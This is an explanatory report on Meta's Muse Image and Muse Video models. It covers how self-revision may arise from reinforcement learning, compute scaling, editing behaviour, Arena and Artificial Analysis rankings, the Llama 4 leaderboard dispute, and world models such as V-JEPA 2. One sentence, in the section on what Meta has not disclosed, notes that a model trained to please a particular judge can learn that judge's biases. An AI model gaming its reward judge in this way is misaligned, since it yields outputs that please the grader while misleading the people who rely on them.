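Suppose that Muse Image makes the magazine page four times. In three attempts, it delivers the faulty formula and earns a reward of 0.5. In the fourth, it checks the draft, fixes the mistake and earns 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the first three attempts have an advantage of −0.5 and the fourth has one of +1.5. *ToolArtist* applies each attempt's advantage to everything the model wrote or drew during that attempt. Training therefore makes every step of the fourth attempt more likely, including the decision to check the draft, although checking earned no reward of its own.

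But training can reinforce revision only if the model already revises its drafts at least occasionally. The first revisions could happen by chance or come from examples the model saw earlier in its training. Before reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained their model on 7,132 examples of a more capable system searching and making pictures.

Researchers at Meta have also trained a model directly to revise its pictures. *Planning Generated Images In Stages*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Lei Zhang and colleagues at Meta and three universities trained BAGEL-7B, an existing model that handles both text and images, to add one element of a picture at a time and check each addition. For the checking stage, they used nearly 7,000 examples that matched the original prompt and nearly 8,300 that did not, with written criticism and corrections from OpenAI's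 GPT-4o. On GenEval, which tests how many of a prompt's details appear in the picture, the model's score rose from 77 to 83 percent. Nothing links this project to Muse Image, but it shows that a model can learn to check its drafts by copying examples.

Meta could mean that nobody wrote a rule or a reward for revising drafts, or that the model had never seen an example of revision before reinforcement learning, which is a much stronger claim. The launch post does not make clear which it is.

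To check the claim, researchers would need the earlier training data, to see whether it included drafts with criticism and corrections. They would also need saved copies of the model from different points in the reinforcement learning. If the behaviour emerged there, the share of requests in which the model revises its work should start near zero and rise. They would need the full reward formula too, because a bonus for using tools or for longer reasoning could encourage revision indirectly. *ToolArtist*, for example, also rewards correct formatting and producing an image, and penalises attempts that run too long.

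The best test would be to repeat the training with the reward based only on the first draft. If self-refinement developed because it improved the final picture, it should not develop in this run. Only Meta can run this experiment, because outsiders have neither the weights nor the training records.

In a separate test, researchers could secretly replace a flawed draft with a flawless one and see whether the model still "corrects" it. This could show whether the content of the model's drafts affects its revisions. Huang and colleagues require this kind of causal link before they classify a system as adapting to its results. They also recommend comparing systems with the same generator, tools and computing budget, because a model that revises its work uses more computing and might do better for that reason alone.

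Meta published an internal comparison in which self-refinement improved the pictures. This is evidence that revision works, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to revise.

### Why more computing helps, and why choosing the best of N does not help for long

With more test-time compute, Muse Image reasons for longer, uses tools more often and makes more revisions. In Meta's internal tests, its Elo rating rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing it used. This means that each doubling adds about the same number of points:

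rating = starting rating + b × log₂(compute)

where compute is a multiple of the starting amount and b is the gain from one doubling. Suppose that b is 20, a number invented for this example. Eight times the computing is three doublings, so it adds 60 points, and people would prefer the result in about 58 percent of comparisons. A thousand times the computing is about ten doublings. It would add 200 points, for a preference of 76 percent. Quality keeps improving, but each step costs twice as much as the one before.

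Muse Image takes a median of about 19 seconds to return a picture, according to OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many AI models. If the wait grew in proportion to computing, eight times as much computing would take about two and a half minutes. That might be acceptable for making an advertisement, but not for sharing a joke in a group chat.

Meta compared this approach with best-of-N, a simpler method that Deutscher says many image generators use. In best-of-N, the model makes several pictures independently and a program picks the best. In Meta's tests, this improved quality at first but soon stopped helping, while using the same amount of computing for reasoning worked considerably better.

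Simple probability explains much of the difference. If each picture has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of N pictures is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table uses two invented cases. The model gets a fairly easy prompt right 30 percent of the time, and a difficult one, such as a diagram with an unfamiliar fact, right once in a thousand attempts.

| Number of pictures | Easy prompt | Difficult prompt |
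|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 1.6% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 6.2% |

Generating more than 16 pictures adds almost nothing for the easy prompt, but even 64 are rarely enough for the difficult one because the model keeps making the same mistake. A web search or a few lines of code could fix it in the first draft. This fits Meta's finding that reasoning and tools help more together than separately. Best-of-N also depends on the program that picks the winner, which may rank an attractive picture with a mistake above a plainer, correct one.

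Meta's result covers only its own model, and the launch post doesn't explain how Meta picked the best picture in the best-of-N tests. A poor way of picking would have made best-of-N look worse than it is.

### Editing over several turns

A user edits a picture by giving it to Muse Image with an instruction. Meta's examples include clearing fog from a valley, restoring an old photograph and changing the price on a parking sign. In a longer conversation, the system applies each new request to the previous result. In one of Meta's examples, a user asked for a living room to be redesigned in a mix of Japanese and Scandinavian styles, then for the original lamp and cabinet back, and then for a before-and-after picture.

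Meta says Muse Image changes exactly what the user asks for, but Runware's *Editing images* says the model redraws the whole picture each time, including the parts that should stay the same. Runware tested this with a photograph of a bicycle in front of a brick wall, removing a bin, a car and a garden hose in three separate edits. The bicycle kept its shape and position, but by the end the bricks had changed slightly. Runware therefore suggests combining several changes into one instruction. Customers cannot recreate a picture later, so they need to save any they want to keep.

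Clear instructions help Muse Image make the intended edit. When Runware asked it to remove "the clutter" from a sideboard, the model removed a vase and a framed print as well as the unopened mail and a phone charger. A second instruction named the mail and the charger, gave their position and listed what should stay, and the model kept the vase and print. Runware's customers have to describe the area to change in words, but users of the Meta AI chatbot can also upload a sketch that shows the edit, according to Deutscher.

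OpenRouter runs single prompts on about 60 models and publishes the results. Muse Image tied for first place at removing one cup from a row of five, and at removing a person along with their shadow and reflection in a shop window. It tied for fifth at changing only the words on a sign. These results support Meta's claims about editing, although one prompt per task is a very small test.

### Combining several reference pictures

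Muse Image can take the subject of a new picture from one image, the clothes from another and the background from a third. One example in Runware's *Composing with multiple reference images* combines separate photographs of a woman, a coat, a bag and an empty gallery. The model drew a new picture instead of pasting cutouts together, and in it the gallery's light falls on the woman and the coat hangs naturally from her shoulders.

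A reference picture shows what something looks like but not what to do with it, so the prompt has to explain, for example, that the woman is wearing the coat and carrying the bag. A picture the prompt doesn't mention can still influence the result. In Meta's app, users can place pictures in the prompt where they mention them, while Runware's customers refer to "the first image" or describe the object.

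Redrawing makes the light and perspective consistent, but it can also change every object a little. The task gets harder with more references because the model has to keep more things recognisable at once. On OpenRouter's test with four references (a person, a jacket, a mug and a room), Muse Image tied for 18th among 62 models. It tied for first when it had to place a single mug in a new setting.

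The arrangement also changes from one run to the next. Runware asked twice for the same lamp on the same desk. The lamp looked the same both times but stood in a different place. More precise instructions about position reduce this variation but don't eliminate it.

### Three plausible designs

Meta has not explained how Muse Image's reasoning and drawing parts are connected. Recent research suggests three possibilities, but matching any of them to Muse Image is an inference.

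One possible design is a single network that produces both words and pictures as tokens. *ToolArtist*, which builds on the token-based model Emu3.5, works this way. It puts reasoning, search requests and drawings into the same sequence, so it can look back at a draft and continue from there. This design fits Meta's statements that Muse Image refines pictures within its chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, and that quality depends on the combined number of text and visual tokens.

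A single model could also generate text as tokens and pictures by flow matching, as BAGEL-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, does. This design would fit Meta's description just as well, since flow matching models can also have visual tokens.

The third possibility is a language model that controls a separate image generator. Huang and colleagues found that most agentic systems have this design, and it would explain the status message about writing a prompt for the image generator. But such a message could also come from a single model, because *ToolArtist* is one and it writes a full description of each picture before drawing it.

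The difference between a single model and a separate generator matters to researchers because it affects what reinforcement learning can improve, though it may not matter much to users. In a single model, a reward for a good picture can improve both the reasoning and the drawing. If the generator is separate and training leaves it unchanged, the language model can learn to give better instructions, but the generator doesn't get better at following them.

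### What Meta has not disclosed

The launch post leaves out the architecture, the number of parameters, and the amount of computing Meta used for training. It also doesn't explain who or what judged the pictures during reinforcement learning. This matters because a model trained to score well with a particular judge can also learn that judge's biases, such as a preference for glossy pictures.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form for the European Union, reports that the training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of images and video. At the 2,304 tokens per image that Movie Gen used, 10 trillion tokens would be about 4.3 billion images, but Muse Image may divide pictures differently, and the total includes video. For text and for audio, Meta chose the range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which is too wide to reveal much about the actual amounts.

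The data came from public datasets, licensed collections, web crawling, AI-generated material and Meta's own services, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also used people's interactions with its AI. Meta did not list the main websites it crawled or say how much data came from each source.

According to the form, Meta collected data until April 2026, so it must have done at least part of the training after Wang told staff about Mango in December. Under "model dependencies", Meta wrote "N/A", which suggests that it does not consider Muse Image a modified version of an already released model such as Muse Spark.

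Some competitors disclose more. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the image generator as a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters and gives the start and end dates of its training.

There are no official figures for the model's size or training data, so invented ones can spread. The Chinese site TraeAI reposted Meta's announcement with an AI-written summary that lists 12 billion parameters and a training set of one billion video clips. Neither number appears in Meta's text.

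## How good is Muse Image compared with its rivals?

On 5 July 2026, two days before its release, Muse Image ranked second to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 in all three of Arena's image rankings, which cover creating a picture from text, editing one picture, and combining several. By mid-November, newer models had moved ahead of it, and it ranked 13th in the first two and 9th in the third, although its text-to-image rating had changed little. It was still unusually cheap for its quality.

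### How close was the July ranking?

Noqta's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Debuts Muse Image and Muse Video AI Models* (2026), a news report from the day after the launch, gives Muse Image a text-to-image rating of 1,280. Noqta relied on Meta's announcement and gave no vote count or margin of error. A month earlier, Arena (2026) rated GPT Image 2 at 1,384, give or take 6 points, based on 44,141 votes. If GPT Image 2 still had roughly that rating in July, it led Muse Image by about 104 points, and people would have preferred its picture in about 65 percent of comparisons between the two.

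Muse Image was in second place but nearly tied with the next model. In June, the models rated closest to GPT Image 2 were from the image company Reve, at 1,280, and Google, at 1,269. If those ratings hadn't changed by July, Muse Image led the next model by at most 11 points, and people would have chosen it over that model 50 to 52 percent of the time. Reve's rating alone had a margin of error of 11 points, because only 3,455 people had voted on its pictures.

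Muse Image probably came closer to GPT Image 2 in editing. In November it was 62 points behind when editing one picture and 55 points behind when combining several, so people would prefer GPT Image 2 in 58 or 59 percent of comparisons. The gaps in July were probably similar, since GPT Image 2's Arena rating for single-image editing hardly changed, from 1,467 in May to 1,462 in November. MAI-Image-2.5 was probably the closest competitor for second place. It had reached that position earlier, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, and by November it had the same single-image rating as Muse Image.

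Ratings from a model's first days can change a lot. When GPT Image 2 joined the rankings in April, Arena announced that it had a text-to-image rating of 1,512 and led the next model by a record 242 points. With that lead, it would win 80 percent of comparisons between the two. By June its rating had fallen by 128 points and its lead had shrunk to 104 points.

### The models that overtook it

Muse Image held second place in the text-to-image ranking for five weeks at most. On 10 August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that the new model had scored 79 points higher than MAI-Image-2.5 and moved ahead of Meta, Google and xAI.

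Muse Image fell from ninth place in Arena's ranking on 31 October, with a rating of 1,269, to 13th on 17 November, with 1,266. The fall doesn't mean that Muse Image had become worse, because two new OpenAI models and one from Microsoft had entered above it, and a Reve model had moved two points ahead of it, which is less than the margin of error.

The table below combines these text-to-image results with Arena's 16 November rankings for editing one picture and for combining several. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, one of two versions of the model that OpenAI released in September, leads in all three.

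| | Text-to-image | Editing one picture | Combining several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Image's rank on 5 July | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Muse Image's rank in mid-November | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Muse Image's rating in November | 1,266 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| GPT Image 2's rating in November | 1,382 | 1,462 | 1,455 |
| Expected preference for GPT Image 2 over Muse Image | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Leader's rating in November | 1,428 | 1,519 | 1,527 |
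| Expected preference for the leader over Muse Image | 72% | 66% | 68% |

OpenAI made five of the twelve models ranked above Muse Image in text-to-image. Microsoft, Reve and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok Imagine) made two each, and Google made one. Models from ByteDance and Krea, an American company that sells creative software, also passed it in combining pictures.

In single-image editing, Muse Image's Arena rating is 119 points below the leader's, which means that people prefer the leader about two times in three. Arena sometimes expresses a rating as a percentage of the leader's, which gives Muse Image 92 percent. That figure makes the two models look closer than they are, because only the difference between ratings matters on an Elo scale.

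Arena also divides text-to-image votes by subject, and Muse Image does less well in art and 3D pictures. It is about 13 points ahead of MAI-Image-2.5 overall, but 23 points behind it in the art ranking of 29 November and 15 points behind it in the 3D ranking of 21 November. Muse Image is outside the top 15 in both of those rankings.

### Quality for the price

Muse Image costs developers about one cent per picture. Arena lists a median of five cents for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and three cents for MAI-Image-2.7. On its charts of rating against cost, Muse Image is on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no model in the chart is both better and at least as cheap. (The charts leave out models whose costs Arena does not know.)

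The price difference depends a lot on the settings. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, lists GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst at about 21 cents per picture on its maximum setting, 21 times the price of Muse Image. Muse Image may still be the better choice for a company that needs thousands of product pictures and can throw away the bad ones, even if people prefer Sunburst two times in three.

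That advantage is already narrowing. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 costs about two cents per picture and leads Muse Image by 54 points in Arena's art ranking, enough to win about 58 percent of comparisons between the two. The price also makes no difference to most people who use Muse Image in Meta's apps, because it is free there up to a limit.

### What Arena's votes leave out

Arena reveals which models made the two pictures only after a visitor has voted, as JikGuard's *You can track the top AI image generators via this new leaderboard* explains. This prevents people from voting for a picture because a famous company made it. Blind voting is a good way to find out which picture people like, but they may like one for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct.

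Arena's voters may miss errors that aren't obvious from looking at an image. They may prefer a beautiful diagram of the Moon's formation to a plain one even if the beautiful one has the stages in the wrong order, because most probably don't know the correct order and few will look it up before voting. They also can't tell whether a QR code works without scanning it. Muse Image uses search and code to avoid such mistakes, so it may get too little credit for this in Arena's votes, though voters may also overlook the mistakes it does make.

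A rating is an average over many pictures, so it is a poor measure of consistency. A model that produces a slightly better picture than its rival every time could have a similar rating to one that produces a superb picture in two attempts out of three and a ruined one in the third. A business that generates advertisements automatically would much prefer the consistent model. The rating doesn't measure speed separately either.

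Arena's voters are also self-selected, and people who visit a website to compare AI models may have different tastes from Instagram users and ask for different things. A model that excels at dramatic fantasy scenes could do well on Arena and still be disappointing for touching up a family photo.

### Llama 4 and private testing

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under invented names, and Meta has been at the centre of a dispute over this. In April 2025 it advertised Llama 4 Maverick's second place in Arena's chatbot ranking, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that position. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when Arena added it. A year later, Fortune (2026) was still writing about "the Llama 4 fiasco".

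Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and updated its rules for companies that submit models.

The criticism soon extended to Arena itself. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the months before Llama 4. They argued that a company can inflate its rating by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. If a company tests 27 equally good models, and each rating has a margin of error of 10 points, the highest rating will typically be about 10 points too high. An error of that size would almost account for any lead Muse Image had over third place in July.

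Arena rejected much of the criticism, replying that all companies could test models before release, that this helped them find out which version people preferred, and that visitors kept voting after a model became public. These new votes gradually remove the effect of luck, but a company that has tested many variants still has an advantage because it knows more about what Arena's visitors like and can train its next model accordingly.

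The dispute was about chatbots, but Muse Image's July ratings also date from before its release, and Meta did not say in its launch post how many variants it had tested. Reassuringly, Muse Image's ranking did not later collapse as Llama 4's had. By 17 November, after 62,120 votes, its text-to-image rating was 1,266, with a margin of error of 4 points. If Noqta's launch figure is right, it had lost 14 points. The Reve and Google models that were closest to it in June had lost 12 and 13 points by November, so the decline was probably a general shift among models of similar quality.

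### A second public vote

Artificial Analysis runs its own comparison of image models, which began with just over 45,000 votes, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. It measures the models' speed separately. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, it originally sent each model a prompt four times a day and averaged the waiting times over two weeks.

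Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* from autumn 2026 ranks Muse Image seventh, with a rating of 1,112 (±10) from 7,777 comparisons. The leaderboard's ratings are not comparable with Arena's because they use a different scale, on which the open model FLUX.2 [dev] has exactly 1,000 points. The ranks are not directly comparable either, because the leaderboard omits several of the newest models, such as GPT-Image-2.6 and MAI-Image-2.7.

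The gaps between models are more useful. On Artificial Analysis, GPT Image 2 leads Muse Image by 59 points, which means voters should prefer it about 58 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent on Arena. Artificial Analysis tested GPT Image 2 at its high setting, while Arena lists it at medium, so different voters and prompts are a more likely reason for the smaller gap than the settings. Google's Nano Banana 2 is 12 points ahead of Muse Image on Artificial Analysis but seems to be about 10 points behind it on Arena, so those two models are probably about equally good.

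Muse Image again does better at editing. It ranks sixth on Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, based on 11,613 comparisons, and is 5 points behind GPT Image 2. Each rating has a margin of error of 8 points, so these votes do not show which is better. At the setting Artificial Analysis used, GPT Image 2 costs about 21 times as much as Muse Image.

### Meta's internal comparisons

Public votes rank whole models, so we can't tell from them which feature makes people prefer one model. To test individual features, Meta used ablation, which means turning off one feature and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. It compared Muse Image with and without web search, and with and without self-refinement. Meta reports that the version with the feature won more often in both comparisons.

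This is a sensible way to test a feature, and the results are plausible because a model that looks up last week's news should draw it more accurately than one that has to guess. But a win rate only measures which of two pictures people prefer, so an infographic with two wrong labels may win against one with five.

The results also depend on what Meta chose to test. For example, the improvement from search on prompts about current events is little guide to results on prompts that don't need search, such as a cat in a hat. Meta did not say in the launch post how it selected the prompts, how many it used, or who judged the images. It had an interest in publishing favorable comparisons.

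Another problem with turning off self-refinement is that Meta let Muse Image revise its drafts during training, so the model may have learned to make a rough first draft and fix it later. Without those revisions, it could look worse than a model that Meta had trained to get the picture right the first time.

Above all, these tests compare Muse Image only with itself, so they can show that search helps, but not that Muse Image with search is more accurate than GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana Pro, which can also search the web. Outsiders would have to test that by giving all the models the same prompts and checking the pictures against known answers.

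### Small tests of lettering, editing and diagrams

The outside tests of specific skills are much smaller than the public votes. OpenRouter's are the most useful because they include rival models. Muse Image's results there ranged from a tie for first at removing objects to a tie for 18th at combining four reference pictures. Like the public votes, these results suggest that it is a strong editor.

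With only one prompt per task, however, a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has a good chance of passing and looking as capable as one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. If each model made ten attempts, the weaker one would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing them all, and the stronger one about a 60 percent chance. That difference matters more than a few places in a ranking to someone removing an unwanted object from hundreds of photographs.

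There is even less evidence on factual diagrams. Runware's pair of bar charts shows why the code tool is useful, but Runware did not give rivals the same task. In Meta's magazine example, the model corrected its own mistake in a formula, but one example isn't enough to establish how often it misses mistakes.

Journalists' reviews give a broader but less precise impression. Schwartz's comparison of Meta AI with two rivals used five prompts and one judge. Fortune wrote that Meta's new visual models "produced impressive results" but didn't describe a test. Such reviews are good for spotting details that a rating misses, such as an odd expression on a face, but with so few pictures, one lucky or unlucky result can easily decide the winner.

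## What became of the video half, and is it a world model?

Meta previewed Muse Video on 7 July 2026 but doesn't appear to have released it under that name by early December. Meta has since announced two features that animate people's avatars, but it is unclear whether either uses Muse Video. The model's text-to-video rank on Arena fell from third to about ninth. As previewed, Muse Video makes clips from written prompts, whereas a world model predicts how a scene will respond to actions.

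### What Meta previewed

Muse Video has the same pretraining base as Muse Image, and 量子位 credits the team led by Jiahui Yu with both models. Meta described Muse Video as competitive in prompt following, visual quality and scene consistency over time. It named audio-video synchronisation and the physical accuracy of fast movement as weaknesses. The launch post doesn't give a maximum clip length, resolution or price, and its only test result is the Arena ranking.

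The nine sample clips and their prompts give a better idea of what Meta wanted from the model. In one clip, a podcast host in front of two posters with slogans complains about the order of the alphabet. Another clip uses paper cutouts, a narrator, the sound of rustling paper and quiet music to explain Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Four of the nine prompts call for speech, which Movie Gen's sound model could not generate. Two are for advertisements, one for a kettle and one for a lemonade.

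A prompt about a family of ducks asks for exactly five ducklings and tells the model never to add, remove or duplicate any. Video generators can make these mistakes when one animal passes behind another. Another prompt has a man juggle and then drop four oranges, but it asks for gentle slow motion, so the clip doesn't test the fast movement that Meta listed as a weakness. Meta chose all these examples, so they don't show how often the model succeeds.

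Fast motion is difficult partly because it occupies few frames. A hand that crosses the picture in a quarter of a second appears in six frames at 24 frames a second. Movie Gen's encoder compressed time by a factor of eight, so the whole movement could fit into a single latent frame. Muse Video may compress time differently, but any model that compresses it heavily has to reconstruct fast movement from very little information. Sound raises a similar problem, since viewers notice when speech and lip movements are even slightly out of sync.

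### From third place to ninth

On 5 July, Muse Video was third on Arena for text-to-video, behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. A later ranking on Arena has one Meta model, almost certainly Muse Video, in ninth place:

| Rank | Company | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,515 ± 15 | 1,777 |
| 2 | Google | 1,511 ± 10 | 21,934 |
| 3 | Alibaba | 1,494 ± 19 | 1,167 |
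| 4 | Black Forest Labs | 1,494 ± 17 | 1,290 |
| 5 | SpaceXAI | 1,491 ± 19 | 1,195 |
| 6 | ByteDance | 1,482 ± 12 | 4,066 |
| 7 | ByteDance | 1,479 ± 8 | 52,864 |
| 8 | MiniMax | 1,462 ± 10 | 7,648 |
| 9 | Meta | 1,456 ± 15 | 2,178 |
| 10 | Alibaba-ATH | 1,427 ± 13 | 22,116 |

This ranking probably dates from early September. Alibaba's third-placed model had few votes, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results, says Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three in the week of 31 August.

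The models were closer than their ranks suggest. The leader was 59 points ahead of Muse Video, so people would prefer the leader's video about 58 percent of the time. Muse Video had a larger lead, 89 points, over the OpenAI model in 11th place, so people would prefer Muse Video's video to that model's about 63 percent of the time. Given the margins of error, Arena put Muse Video's rank anywhere from sixth to ninth.

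Muse Video fell in the rankings mainly because six more models passed it in two months. One came from Black Forest Labs, which Meta had been paying for image technology. Seedance 2.0 fell in a similar way. Arena (2026) ranked a ByteDance model, evidently Seedance 2.0, first on 12 May with 1,457 points. By September it had gained 22 points but dropped to seventh.

The two Seedance models were still sixth and seventh in the week of 9 to 15 November, and Wan 3.0 was eighth, according to 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). In September, Muse Video was 23 and 26 points behind the Seedance models. Unless its rating improved relative to theirs, it was ninth or lower by mid-November.

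Built-in sound, which Meta emphasised in July, no longer sets a model apart. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) calls it "a baseline expectation" and says that clips now usually last 15 to 30 seconds, while two of Meta's sample prompts specify about ten. The article also reports that a model with open weights has reached the top three in Artificial Analysis's video ranking.

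### Who can use it?

In July, Meta promised Muse Video to creators and Meta AI users, but there is no clear evidence that creators have since received a tool for making clips with it. Developers probably cannot buy access either, because Meta's developer website promotes Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Image and the transcription model Muse Voice Transcribe, but not Muse Video.

Meta's naming makes other reports harder to interpret. On 8 September the company launched a personal assistant called Muse, so a headline about a "Muse video" may be about the assistant rather than the video model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says users can name the assistant and create an avatar for it.

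Later that month, at its Connect conference, Meta announced video avatars that give the assistant an animated face during conversations. gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (2026) doesn't identify the model that animates them. A face in a live conversation has to react almost immediately, while most text-to-video models generate a whole clip before anyone can watch it. Meta may therefore have used a faster, specialised system.

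The dance feature is a more likely use of Muse Video. In early November Wang announced on X that people could turn their Muse avatars into dancing videos, and Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* reported that the feature was coming to Instagram Stories. Muse Video produces this kind of output, a short clip that the user waits for. But Meta could also make these clips with a smaller model that only transfers recorded dance moves to a still picture, and the connection to Muse Video is still a guess.

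### What makes something a world model?

A world model predicts the next state of a scene from its present state and an action. In mathematical terms, it learns the probability

p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the state at time t, a_t is the action taken at that time, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. Suppose that a cup stands near the edge of a table. If the action is a push away from the edge, the model should predict that the cup slides across the table, and if the action is a push towards the edge, that it falls. A robot can use such predictions to compare several actions before it moves.

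A text-to-video model learns a different probability:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T | c)

Here x₁ to x_T are all the frames of the clip and c is the prompt. If the prompt describes a cup falling off a table, the model can produce a convincing fall, but the prompt already specifies the outcome. The user also cannot intervene partway through. A generator like Movie Gen works on all the frames together, so later frames influence earlier ones. A world model has to work forwards in time because later actions have not been chosen yet.

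Planning also requires many predictions in a row, each starting from the last. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A ten-second clip can look excellent even if the model that made it would soon make serious mistakes in a longer sequence of events.

Some video generators accept actions. According to gen-ai.news, Runway's GWM 2 model produces pictures and sound in real time and responds to timed actions. Such a model is both a video generator and a world model, so the two categories overlap. Whether generating video is a good way to learn how the world works remains in dispute.

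### The case for learning physics from video

Researchers who favour video generation argue that a model cannot predict video well without learning some physics. For example, it has to get the curve of a thrown ball right and keep track of a person who is hidden behind a tree. Nobody needs to label the data, because the next part of each video is the correct answer. There is also far more video of ordinary objects than data from robots.

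OpenAI made this case when it introduced the first Sora. *Video generation models as world simulators* (Brooks, Peebles and colleagues, 2024) argued that scaling up video models was a promising route to general simulators of the physical world. It cited abilities that nobody had programmed, such as keeping objects consistent as the camera moved, but acknowledged that Sora could not reliably show glass shattering or a bite mark left in food.

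Google makes a similar claim for its newer models. Google DeepMind says Gemini Omni combines physical common sense with Gemini's general knowledge to reason about what should happen next in a scene. This product description doesn't include a measurement of how often the model is right.

Some experiments support the idea that better video models also get better at related problems. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave pictures of mazes to Veo 3 and asked it to generate videos of the solutions. It found a valid route within ten attempts for 78 percent of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2. Neither model had special training for mazes. Finding a path isn't physics, though, and a system that needs ten attempts also needs a way to tell which one is correct.

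### LeCun's objection and V-JEPA 2

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued that predicting pixels is the wrong goal because much of what happens in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. A driver needs to know whether the car ahead will brake, but not how each roadside leaf will move. A model that tries to produce every pixel uses much of its capacity on details like the leaves. When OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, LeCun objected that making realistic video from a prompt did not show that a system understood the physical world.

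*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out his alternative, a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of a scene without having to draw it. This representation is a list of numbers that can keep the position of the car and leave out the leaves.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, put this idea into practice at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a model with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the program hides parts of a clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into a representation, and a second network, the predictor, uses it to estimate the representation of the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference between the estimate and the target:

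loss = average of |P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that supplies the target.

If the encoder gave every video the same representation, the predictor would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. The researchers prevent this by adjusting only E and P to reduce the error. The copy Ē is a running average of the encoder's earlier versions, so it changes gradually and training cannot directly move the target to match the prediction.

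At this stage the model doesn't use actions in its predictions, so it doesn't yet meet the definition of a world model given above. In a second stage, the team kept the encoder fixed and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm and records of the arm's movements. The new predictor estimates the next representation from the current one and a movement of the arm.

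To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The program tries out hundreds of possible movements in the predictor and looks for the one whose result comes closest to the goal:

best action = the a that minimises |P(z_t, a) − z_goal|

where z_t and z_goal are the representations of the present scene and the goal picture. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again. In two laboratories whose robots had not supplied any training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials. It managed the same task with a box in 65 percent.

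The team also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they had adapted to predict the effects of the robot's movements. Cosmos took about four minutes to choose each movement, considering 80 candidates at a time. V-JEPA 2 considered 800 at a time and took 16 seconds, making it about 150 times as fast per candidate. In this comparison, V-JEPA 2 completed the cup task in 80 percent of trials and Cosmos in none.

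This is good evidence for LeCun's argument about computation, at least in robotics. It is weaker evidence that video generators learn less about the world, because Cosmos might have done better with more time to search. The V-JEPA 2 team also compared its own model with Cosmos in only ten trials per task. For longer tasks, V-JEPA 2 still needed people to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the arm holding the cup.

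### How well do video generators follow physical laws?

It's hard to test whether a model has learned physics from internet video, because nobody knows exactly what was in its training data. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes. The shapes moved at a constant speed, collided, or followed the curve of a thrown ball. The models generated the rest of each video from its first few frames, and a program measured the speed of the shapes in the result.

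With more data, up to three million videos, and larger models, the errors became very small for speeds within the training range of 1 to 4 units. For slower and faster balls, the errors were roughly ten times as large or more, and more data and larger models didn't solve this. In another test, the researchers trained a model on slow and fast balls but left out the speeds in between. Given a ball moving at a medium speed, the model tended to continue the video with a slow or fast one.

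A model that had learned the law of constant motion would not make this mistake, because the law is the same at every speed. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were copying the most similar training examples. Colour had the strongest influence on which examples they copied, followed by size, speed and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a blue square.

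The team got a more encouraging result for video generation with scenes that combined several kinds of objects. It trained models on either 6 or 60 types of combination, then tested them on new ones. People judged 67 percent of the videos physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 types, and 10 percent when it had trained on 60. Varied data therefore helps a model recombine events from its training. A commercial generator trains on so many kinds of event that it may seldom need to do more than recombine them, which could explain why its videos usually look right.

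In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models on real events. They filmed 66 situations involving solid objects, liquids, light, heat or magnetism, such as falling dominoes and paint smeared on glass. They filmed each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model received the first three seconds, or a single frame if it could not accept video, and had to generate the remaining five.

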